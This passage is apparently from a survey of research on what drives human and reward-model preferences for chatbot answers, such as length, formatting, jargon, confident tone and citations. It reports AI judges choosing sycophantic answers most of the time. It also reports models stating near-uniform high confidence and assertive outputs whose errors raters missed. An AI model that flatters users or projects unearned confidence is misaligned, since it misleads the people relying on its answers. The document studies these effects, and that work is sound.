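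The researchers tested the method with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to a share of the words in the reviews that did, and a reward model scored all the versions. One review that began "It wsa great" scored −7.6. When OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so comparing only those two versions would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected version to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6, which showed that the vowel had made no difference. Over the whole set of reviews, the error from a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero.

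For an answer $y$ that lacks the feature, the double rewrite estimates the feature's effect as

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0))$$

$R$ is the reward model's score, $\text{Re}(\cdot, 1)$ is a rewrite that adds the feature, and $\text{Re}(\cdot, 0)$ is a rewrite that removes it. The average of $\delta$ over many answers is correct if the rewrites' side effects are the same, on average, when adding the feature as when removing it, and if those side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

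The first assumption is reasonable for typos but doubtful for length. A model asked to lengthen an answer will often add a new claim, and when it shortens the result it may cut a different one. The errors also cancel only on average, while a human rater sees one pair at a time, with any flaws it has. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge them.

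For several leading reward models, the method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Much of the models' apparent preference for length therefore came from other qualities of long answers. The same could be true of people, but testing that requires human raters.

### Five features judged separately

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people double-rewritten pairs for five features common in chatbots' writing: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature. The length, structure and jargon pairs started with one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The sycophancy pairs used questions that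 express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness pairs used questions about research on language technology.

Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie, and the majority vote decided the result. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person could judge at most three pairs and had to explain each choice in writing. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

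| Feature added | Human majority chose it | Reward models chose it | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 40 of 95 pairs |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often than people | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | much less often than the reward models | about 61% | 56 of 98 |

The last column follows from the published agreement rates and excludes pairs in which neither version won a majority. The human percentages match the same totals: 85 of 95 pairs for structure, 30 of 89 for length and 19 of 91 for jargon.

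People preferred the structured version about nine times in ten, but the longer version only about one time in three. There were few pairs, so the 95% intervals run from about 82% to 94% for structure and from about 25% to 44% for length. Both intervals exclude 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. Formatting and padding should therefore be judged separately, although critics of arena votes often treat them as one problem.

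Averaging over the five features hides this difference. On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36). The human average combines a strong liking for structure with a dislike of jargon and padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial chatbots as judges. The chatbots chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

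### How much the raters agreed about length

The majority votes overstate how much raters agreed about length. All three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs, fewer than the 22 or so expected if each had picked one of the two versions at random. Ties may explain the shortfall, since two votes for one version and one for a tie would presumably count as a two-to-one split.

If no dissenting vote was a tie, the longer version received between 39% and 50% of individual votes, and the structured version between 70% and 77%. These ranges are a better comparison with arena win rates, because each arena vote comes from one person. The range for structure includes the 74% that Movva and colleagues' results imply for lists in Community Alignment. The raters did not favour the longer version and probably leaned towards the shorter one. They also disagreed often, which fits Zhang and colleagues'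 finding that length and detail were the most common reason for disagreement.

### When ordinary votes point the wrong way

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%.

When the researchers varied jargon separately, the majority rejected it on about four pairs in five, although an analyst with only the ordinary data would conclude that people mildly like it. Answers with technical terms may have won in the ordinary data because they tended to be better informed, despite the terms. A regression on arena votes could give a wrong estimate of people's preference for length in the same way.

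The two sources agree on the direction of structure's effect but not on its size. The researchers suggest that a feature is more noticeable when nothing else differs between two answers. In ordinary pairs, one answer may also be wrong or irrelevant, and structure then matters less.

The training data plausibly explain why the reward models favoured structure and jargon, since answers with more of either had won more often than they lost. The data explain the preference for length less well, because the correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter version.

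### What else the rewrites changed

The paper's example shows how hard it is to change length alone. The short version says in 10 words that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version uses 41 words and adds information, including a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification" and hedges the benefits with "may experience". Someone who chose the short version could have been rejecting the jargon or the hedging. The experiment shows that people disliked GPT-4o's way of lengthening an answer, but a good writer might have made the longer version more appealing.

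The structure pairs have similar problems. GPT-4o was told to make the answer "more structured", so it was free to reorganize the content as well as add bullet points. The published instruction for removing the structure again is a word-for-word copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This may just be a printing error. But if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the supposedly plain versions could have kept their lists and lost some friendly phrases, and the 89.5% would not measure a preference for structure.

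The conditions also differed from those in an arena. The researchers told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting, and warned that they would not accept careless work. These instructions may have made people notice the layout more, and should also have discouraged skimming. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a preference for length that depends on skimming.

The result for structure is more informative because raters had to give reasons, which made them think about their choice. But a rater can plausibly justify choosing almost any list by saying it is "easier to read".

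### Correcting the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to bring the reward models' preferences closer to people's. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, such as padding or jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

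Training against length, jargon and vagueness together had these effects:

| Feature added | Reward models chose it before | After | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | – |

The correction lowered scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by only about 0.9%. But a reward model can choose longer answers as rarely as people do and still choose them in different cases. Correcting for length alone reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority by 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0, so there may have been no improvement.

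The correction for structure seems to have made the reward models worse at matching human preferences. They had chosen structured answers as often as people did, and the extra training reduced that rate by about 10 percentage points. Their disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is also within the margin of error, but one would expect it after training a model to reject something people like.

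### Lawyers and the longer answer

*JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026, used much longer answers and expert raters. It had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or a checklist for closing a deal, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, took part. The better answer was almost always the longer one, so their votes could not show whether they were rewarding quality or length.

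The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the original had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. The lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before.

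| The excellent answer's opponent | Judgments | Excellent answer won when longer | Excellent answer won when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answer went from being clearly preferred to being slightly disfavored. The overall drop was about 27 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 41).

To estimate how much of the original lead came from length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it:

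$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the lead associated with length, and $Q$ is the rest. Half the difference between the two win rates gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves $Q$ = 7.0. On this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point lead, and the excellent answer would win 57% of comparisons at equal length. The intervals are wide, so length's share could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

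The researchers warn that $L$ does not measure bias. Claude wrote each new version afresh with more room instead of padding the old one, so the new versions may have contained more useful analysis, and a lawyer who chose one may have judged well. Choosing new text to fit a word count could also have changed its quality in other ways. The lawyers had also seen the excellent answer before, but not the new answer it was compared with. A second group re-judging the original pairs would show whether that familiarity mattered.

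Two other results fit the idea that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. If they had rewarded the extra content, a gap of 2,000 words should have influenced them more than a gap of 200. The researchers suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

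The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, or about six minutes to compare three answers to the same task in three pairs. The published length ratios and word gaps suggest that the three answers typically totaled about 4,500 words. To read them all in six minutes, a lawyer would have to read about 750 words a minute, roughly three times the normal rate, so many of the lawyers must have skimmed. The researchers also suggest that part of the time saved by comparing answers instead of scoring each one against a checklist may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

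### Why padding lost and the longer legal answers won

The Prolific raters rejected longer answers that the lawyers might have chosen. One of two good explanations is that the longer texts differed, because GPT-4o mostly lengthened the existing content while Claude could add new points. If so, both groups judged sensibly, and neither preferred length for its own sake.

The other explanation is that the groups read differently. The Prolific raters compared two short answers to an everyday question and had to justify their choice, while the lawyers had only a few minutes to read thousands of words of legal analysis. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, length swayed only the students who knew little about the subject. The lawyers knew their subject well, but they couldn't have made much use of that knowledge if they skimmed.

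Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing lawyers legal answers alongside padded copies with the same content. If the lawyers still chose the longer version, they would be using length as a shortcut to judge quality. If they rejected it, they probably preferred the original longer answers for their content.

Formatting is easier to test because it doesn't require a language model. A short program can strip the heading, bold and bullet formatting from an answer without changing a word. Until someone runs that test with enough raters, the experimental evidence that people like formatting for its own sake comes mainly from 95 rewritten pairs, some of which may differ in more than formatting.

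The evidence on padding is also thin, but people who read both versions carefully did not favor the padded one. The length effect in arena votes therefore probably comes from what longer answers add, or from voters who don't read closely enough to notice when the extra text adds nothing.

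## Do people prefer confident answers?

Surge AI thought the wrong cake-pan answer won because it sounded surer than the correct one. A general preference for confidence is harder to identify than one for length or lists, because "confident" can mean at least four things. An answer can be direct, giving people what they asked for instead of deflecting or asking a question back. It can be free of hedges, as in "The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" instead of "I think it's Port Vila". It can state a high probability, such as "90% sure". Or it can take a firm side on a contested question, such as whether abortion should be legal. Someone who likes direct answers may not want a chatbot's firm opinions, but studies often measure two of these qualities together.

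### Confidence in different sets of votes

Movva and colleagues used an automated method to find features, several of which concern confidence. The table shows how each of these changed the predicted win rate, with length held constant. A change of −14 points means that an answer with the feature wins about 43% of the time against an otherwise equal answer.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
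|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
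| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 (not significant) |

Raters clearly disliked noncommittal answers, but most of these features combine hesitant wording with failure to answer. The HH-RLHF result doesn't show whether raters would also reject "I'm not certain, but the museum probably closes at five". PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, partly separates the two. There, giving a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing was associated with a gain of 9 points, and using tentative instead of assertive wording with a gain of 3, small enough to be chance. This suggests raters mind a missing answer more than a tentative one, although tentative wording may be unusually welcome when the request is dangerous.

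Arena's large penalty for cautious answers has a similar problem. Its voters also penalized refusals (−31 points), often choosing an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Some of the cautious answers they rejected were probably watered-down responses to the kinds of requests that also drew refusals.

PRISM's participants disliked both firm opinions and a refusal to give any view. They favored neutral discussion of religion (+9). This is hard to call a bias, because someone who asks a chatbot about abortion may well want the arguments without being told what to think. However, the feature labels are only rough guides. One PRISM feature described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral tone had a change of −8 points, while another with nearly the same description had a change of +5.

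Many people in Community Alignment asked for advice, and good advice often depends on the person. One rater chose an answer about the language skills needed for a job because it distinguished everyday roles from senior ones, and complained that another answer was "too strict".

### Hedges lose more than assurances gain

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four datasets used to train a reward model and found that raters preferred plain statements, such as "It's Port Vila", to ones with added assurances, such as "I'm certain it's Port Vila". Raters chose plain text 9% more often than assured text, and expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Expressions of uncertainty were also more common in rejected texts (5.02% against 4.47%), and raters preferred both plain and assured text to uncertain text.

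The reward model had learned a stronger version of the same preference. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, assured ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

Arena votes from 2023 show a similar asymmetry. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers behind about 5,200 votes on 29 properties, then estimated how much each property mattered for different kinds of request. Admitting limits was among the three least-liked properties in all nine groups of requests that they highlighted, from advice to creative writing, but sounding authoritative was never among the three most-liked. When a request was unclear, helping to clarify what the user meant was among the three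 most-liked properties, so voters accepted uncertainty about the question when there was a reason for it.

None of these comparisons holds the quality of the answer constant. A model may hedge because it doesn't know the answer, so voters who reject the hedged answer may be rejecting a worse one. Admitting limits also often means not doing what the user asked, and voters' dislike of answers that admit limits was especially clear for unsafe requests.

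Raters can also agree on which answer sounds more confident but disagree on which they prefer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives an example in which all seven human raters agreed on which of two answers was more hedged and which was more direct, but five preferred the direct answer and two the hedged one. A single example can't show how common such splits are.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Testing whether tone affects how well people spot mistakes requires varying the tone deliberately, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added instructions that raters couldn't see. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the subject well. Another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if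 it didn't. Others varied the complexity of the language.

Separate groups of crowd workers rated the quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and judged how assertive and complex they were. The researchers told the workers marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group marked a factual error in an output, excluding refusals.

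| Tone the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the researchers found the fewest, and missed most of the errors in the assertive ones. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of something in the request. The crowd marked these in 2.6% of assertive outputs and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers marked them in 19.3% and 14.6%.

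The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages match 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the difference could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. But chance can't explain the gap between the crowd's 2.2% error rate for assertive outputs and the researchers' 24.6%. The crowd trusted those outputs far too much, whether or not tone affects accuracy.

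The effect on overall quality is less clear. Assertive outputs received slightly higher scores than those with no instruction, and cautious ones received the lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin, an answer that would score poorly even without a bias towards confidence.

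Across all the outputs, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality, but raters may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. Earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The workers marked more factual errors in them, though being off topic doesn't make an answer false. People who think an answer is bad seem to rate it lower on every criterion.

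### Stated probabilities

A number should be easier to interpret than a tone. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten when it states 90% confidence, it is well calibrated, and readers can decide how much checking each answer needs. The usual measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

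Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. If someone is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 0.3.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* applied the same measure to the models' own confidence and to the confidence of people who had read their explanations. The people's error was much larger, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it. Longer explanations also gave people unearned confidence in the same study, which may partly explain the appeal of length.

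Having a model state its confidence as a number helps only if the number varies with the model's accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Reward models can favor high confidence scores regardless of the answer's quality. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench. One copy ended with a random confidence score between 7 and 10, the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. This is reasonable for a good answer, but a low score on a bad answer is more honest and more useful to the reader.

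This experiment is only indirect evidence about people. Preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores, so the reward models can't have learned from raters' choices between a 9 and a 2. They may have extended a preference for assured wording to numbers, or learned from other text that high scores are good. Researchers could easily run the equivalent test on people by showing them the same right and wrong answers with high and low scores attached.

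### When confidence is a useful cue

In 2004, the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone described a confidence heuristic, the tendency to assume that the more confident of two advisers knows more. This is sensible if more confident advisers are more likely to be right, but otherwise it misleads people.

Suppose a voter sees a firm answer and a hedged one, and exactly one of them is correct. If firm answers are right with probability $a$ and hedged ones with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, the chance that the firm answer is the correct one is

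$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}$$

In multiple-choice tests of nine models from 2023, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that 53% of answers expressing certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those expressing uncertainty. At these rates, a voter choosing between one answer of each kind, only one of them correct, would be right 71% of the time by always picking the certain one. This works here even though the models were badly overconfident, because the voter only has to decide which answer is better. Someone who acts on the winning answer needs it to be correct, and answers expressing certainty were wrong almost half the time.

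The heuristic fails when something other than knowledge determines the tone, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where a hidden instruction set it. If the researchers' error rates are accurate, 75.4% of assertive outputs and 87.5% of cautious ones had no factual errors. The same formula then gives only a 30% chance that the assertive output is the error-free one. Arena battles may often be similar. One model may sound surer than another because its developer trained it to, and voters can then infer little from the difference in tone about which answer is right.

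People can learn how far to trust a model's tone if they find out when its answers were wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested this with a trivia game about obscure capital cities, in which an AI agent called Marvin offered answers. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer instead. Each version had 25 players, but the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players.

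When Marvin sounded sure only of correct answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time over 50 rounds. In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with great confidence during the first 20 rounds, such as naming Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time. Marvin's tone was reliable again in the last 30 rounds, but players still made the right decision only 86% of the time. Too much hesitation did less lasting damage to players' judgment than overconfidence. When Marvin had instead been too hesitant about five correct answers, players recovered almost completely, to 98%.

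In a version of the game without feedback, players relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and almost as often when it expressed neither certainty nor doubt. A chatbot that omits its doubts therefore sounds confident to most people, which may be why raters didn't reward added assurances.

Arena voters rarely get the feedback that Marvin's players had. Someone who votes for a confident but wrong answer about a cake pan may discover the mistake only while baking, after the vote has been recorded.

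Hedges can help when they are placed on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the turns where an AI was wrong reduced acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34% and barely changed acceptance of correct turns (79% to 74%). This placement required knowing in advance which turns were wrong. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 fell on correct turns, and acceptance of those turns dropped from 87% to 49%. A voter who has seen many misplaced hedges has some reason to dislike hedges.

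How people respond to a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard expressions of uncertainty in Japanese than the same expressions translated into English. Averaging votes across languages could therefore hide differences in how people respond to the same degree of doubt.

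Whether a preference for confidence is a bias depends on what the voter is rejecting. Preferring an answer to a deflection mostly reflects what voters value, and few would give up that preference if they thought about it. Preferring a firm answer to a hedged one is reasonable when the firm answer is right or the hedge adds no information. It becomes a bias when the voter picks a firm wrong answer over a hedged one that is correct or equally wrong. The errors that crowd workers missed suggest that this happens, but vote data don't show how often because they rarely include which answers were right.

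### Citations as a sign of credibility

Citations can make an answer look trustworthy, much as a confident tone does, but readers can check them. In *Search Arena*, the number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which means that between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, and citations that contradicted the claim they were attached to had no significant effect.

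Citing technology sites, community blogs and social media was also associated with slightly more wins, and citing Wikipedia with slightly fewer. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date on recent events. If so, voters were paying some attention to whether a source suited the question. These results are all correlations. The results on whether citations supported their claims come from only about 800 conversations, which an AI model labeled.

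*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found a different preference among researchers judging scientific answers. It analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, whose raters had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more diverse sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Length had no significant effect in the same analysis, which also accounted for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival.

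Expertise may explain why these raters were less impressed by extra citations, but the two studies measured slightly different things. The SciArena estimate compares answers whose sources are equally diverse, so a higher count mostly means citing the same papers again. *Search Arena* didn't adjust its count for source diversity, so some of its voters may have been rewarding a wider range of sources.

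## How far shared taste in style raises measured agreement

Two raters who both like lists will often choose the same answer, even if they look for quite different things in the content. Arena normally has only one voter per pair of answers, so its data can't be used to measure how much agreement arises this way. The evidence has to come from studies in which several people judged the same answers.

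### Arena voters and experts

In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS compared voters' choices with those of two experts, both graduate students at UC Berkeley. It randomly chose battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them and checked facts with search engines, taking three to five minutes per battle. Voters agreed with experts on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles. The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 ones.

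These rates are high partly because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Voters preferred it to Llama in 81% of battles, and Expert 1 did in 89%. Even if voters and Expert 1 had chosen independently at those rates, they would have agreed about 75% of the time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published win rates and are approximate, because ties may affect win rates and agreement rates differently.

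| Opponent and raters | Agreement | Expected from win rates alone | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: voters and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama: voters and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama: the two experts | 89.8% | 79.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5: voters and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5: voters and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5: the two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

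Voters and experts clearly agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model, but they agreed much less about which battles were exceptions. Kappa also depends on how the choices are labeled. For the first row, it would be about 0.46 if the choices were labeled "left" and "right" instead of by model name.

LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. It thought voters agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other mainly because voters made mistakes or missed factual errors.

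### Agreement before and after filtering

Agreement is lower in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, with kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced MultiPref. Both kappas are quadratic-weighted, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. On MultiPref's five-step scale, the penalty when two raters significantly prefer opposite answers is 16 times the penalty when they are one step apart.

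The figure for HelpSteer2 includes judgments left out of the original release. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe raising agreement on helpfulness scores from a kappa of 0.465 in the early data to 0.706, and then to 0.791. They clarified the guidelines, which probably removed some real confusion. But they also called in two more raters when the original three disagreed strongly, and kept only the three judgments that agreed most. Their vendor removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still disagreed. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations.

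Selecting judgments for agreement can create agreement where there was none. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three always match, so keeping those three gives perfect agreement. The effect is less extreme in HelpSteer2, because it uses five-point scores and at most about a fifth of its samples had five raters. But a rater who consistently prefers short answers could also look untrustworthy if most others prefer long ones.

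*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives a kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset of 9,125 pairs. The unfiltered kappa of 0.389 is a better guide to how often people agree about AI answers. Taken alone, the higher figure makes agreement look nearly universal.

### A model of two raters

A simple model shows how a shared taste in style can produce agreement between people whose values are unrelated. Suppose two raters compare a left and a right answer, and rater $i$ forms the judgment

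$$D_i = S + V_i$$

The rater picks the left answer if $D_i$ is positive and the right one if it is negative. $S$ is the effect of style, which is the same for both raters. $V_i$ is the effect of the rater's own values and is independent of the other rater's. Both vary from pair to pair, following normal distributions centered on zero. The share of the variance that comes from style is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_V^2}$$

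This share is also the correlation between the two raters' judgments. To turn it into an agreement rate, picture each rater as an arrow on a flat surface, with an angle between the arrows whose cosine is $r$. Each pair of answers is a random direction, and a rater picks left if that direction is within 90 degrees of their arrow. When $r$ is 0, the arrows are at right angles and the raters disagree half the time. When $r$ is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, and they disagree on 60/180, or a third, of pairs. In general,

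$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Each rater picks left half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $2P - 1$. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates from any dataset.

| Share of variance from style ($r$) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.59 |

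With $r$ at 0.5, the raters agree on two pairs in three, though their values have nothing in common. If they then judge new answers that differ just as much in style but have only a quarter of the variance from values, style accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the total variance. Agreement rises to 80% and kappa to 0.59. A researcher might conclude that the raters now have more in common, although only the answers have changed.

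The formula would be the same if the shared part were accuracy instead of style, so an agreement rate alone can't be used to tell which one raters share. The model also assumes that raters perceive style in the same way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers some support for this, since people who rated how alike two answers were agreed more about form than about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.606 for form and 0.329 for meaning. The gap nearly disappeared under a looser measure, where two ratings were at most one point apart in 84.1% of comparisons for form and 81.5% for meaning. The study measured perceived similarity, so its raters may have noticed the same layout and still disagreed about whether they liked it.

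AI judges come close to the extreme case. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models that reason before answering with models that don't. Five versions of an AI judge each preferred the reasoning model in 87.4% to 98.8% of decisive comparisons on average, so they must have agreed with one another most of the time. People preferred it in only 58.0% of their votes and varied much more. The judges agreed with people only 64.9% of the time, and their shared preference was partly associated with surface style.

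### Answers too similar to reveal differences in values

The illustration in which answers differ less in values resembles how developers usually collect votes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers people choose between differ enough to reveal what they value in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study that produced the Community Alignment dataset.

The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or with talking to their mother, and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's ordinary answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. Most sets used one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, either traditional against secular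 values or economic and physical security against self-expression. All the answers were two or three sentences long, which left little room for differences in length or layout.

People's choices varied widely within every country but little between countries. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

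Some of the variation among people was probably noise. Each person saw only about 14 sets built on the two contrasts, or seven for each if the sets were evenly divided, and the main analysis excluded cases where they chose the ordinary answer. With so few choices, even people who picked at random would get noticeably different scores. Participants were also judging answers to other people's requests and may have chosen for reasons unrelated to these values.

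The finding about the models doesn't depend on those scores. Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly with each word picked partly at random, which changes the wording but seldom the values. When four answers were produced this way, only 15% of sets on average included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasized security. If all four answers to a question about grief are secular, someone who wants a religious answer can't vote for one.

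The remedy is to have one model write all four answers together and instruct it to make them "represent diverse values". The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with one that emphasized security rose to 53%, though the researchers didn't specifically ask for either.

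To test whether a training method can miss values when it uses ordinary answers, the researchers had an AI judge always choose the more traditional answer, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on its choices. After training on choices between ordinary answers from 21 models, the Llama model was more traditional than the original in only 52.9% of comparisons. After training on choices between deliberately varied answers from a single model, it was more traditional in 81.6%. The judge had the same preference both times, but had little chance to express it when choosing between ordinary answers.

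In the two-rater model, ordinary sampling reduces the variance from values, but agreement rises only if differences in style shrink less than differences in values. That is plausible in an arena, where two companies' models may express similar values but write at different lengths. It is less likely for two answers from the same model, which may be similar in both values and style.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can study agreement directly. But asking for diverse values didn't hold style constant, since the answers still differed in their use of lists.

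### How much agreement style could explain

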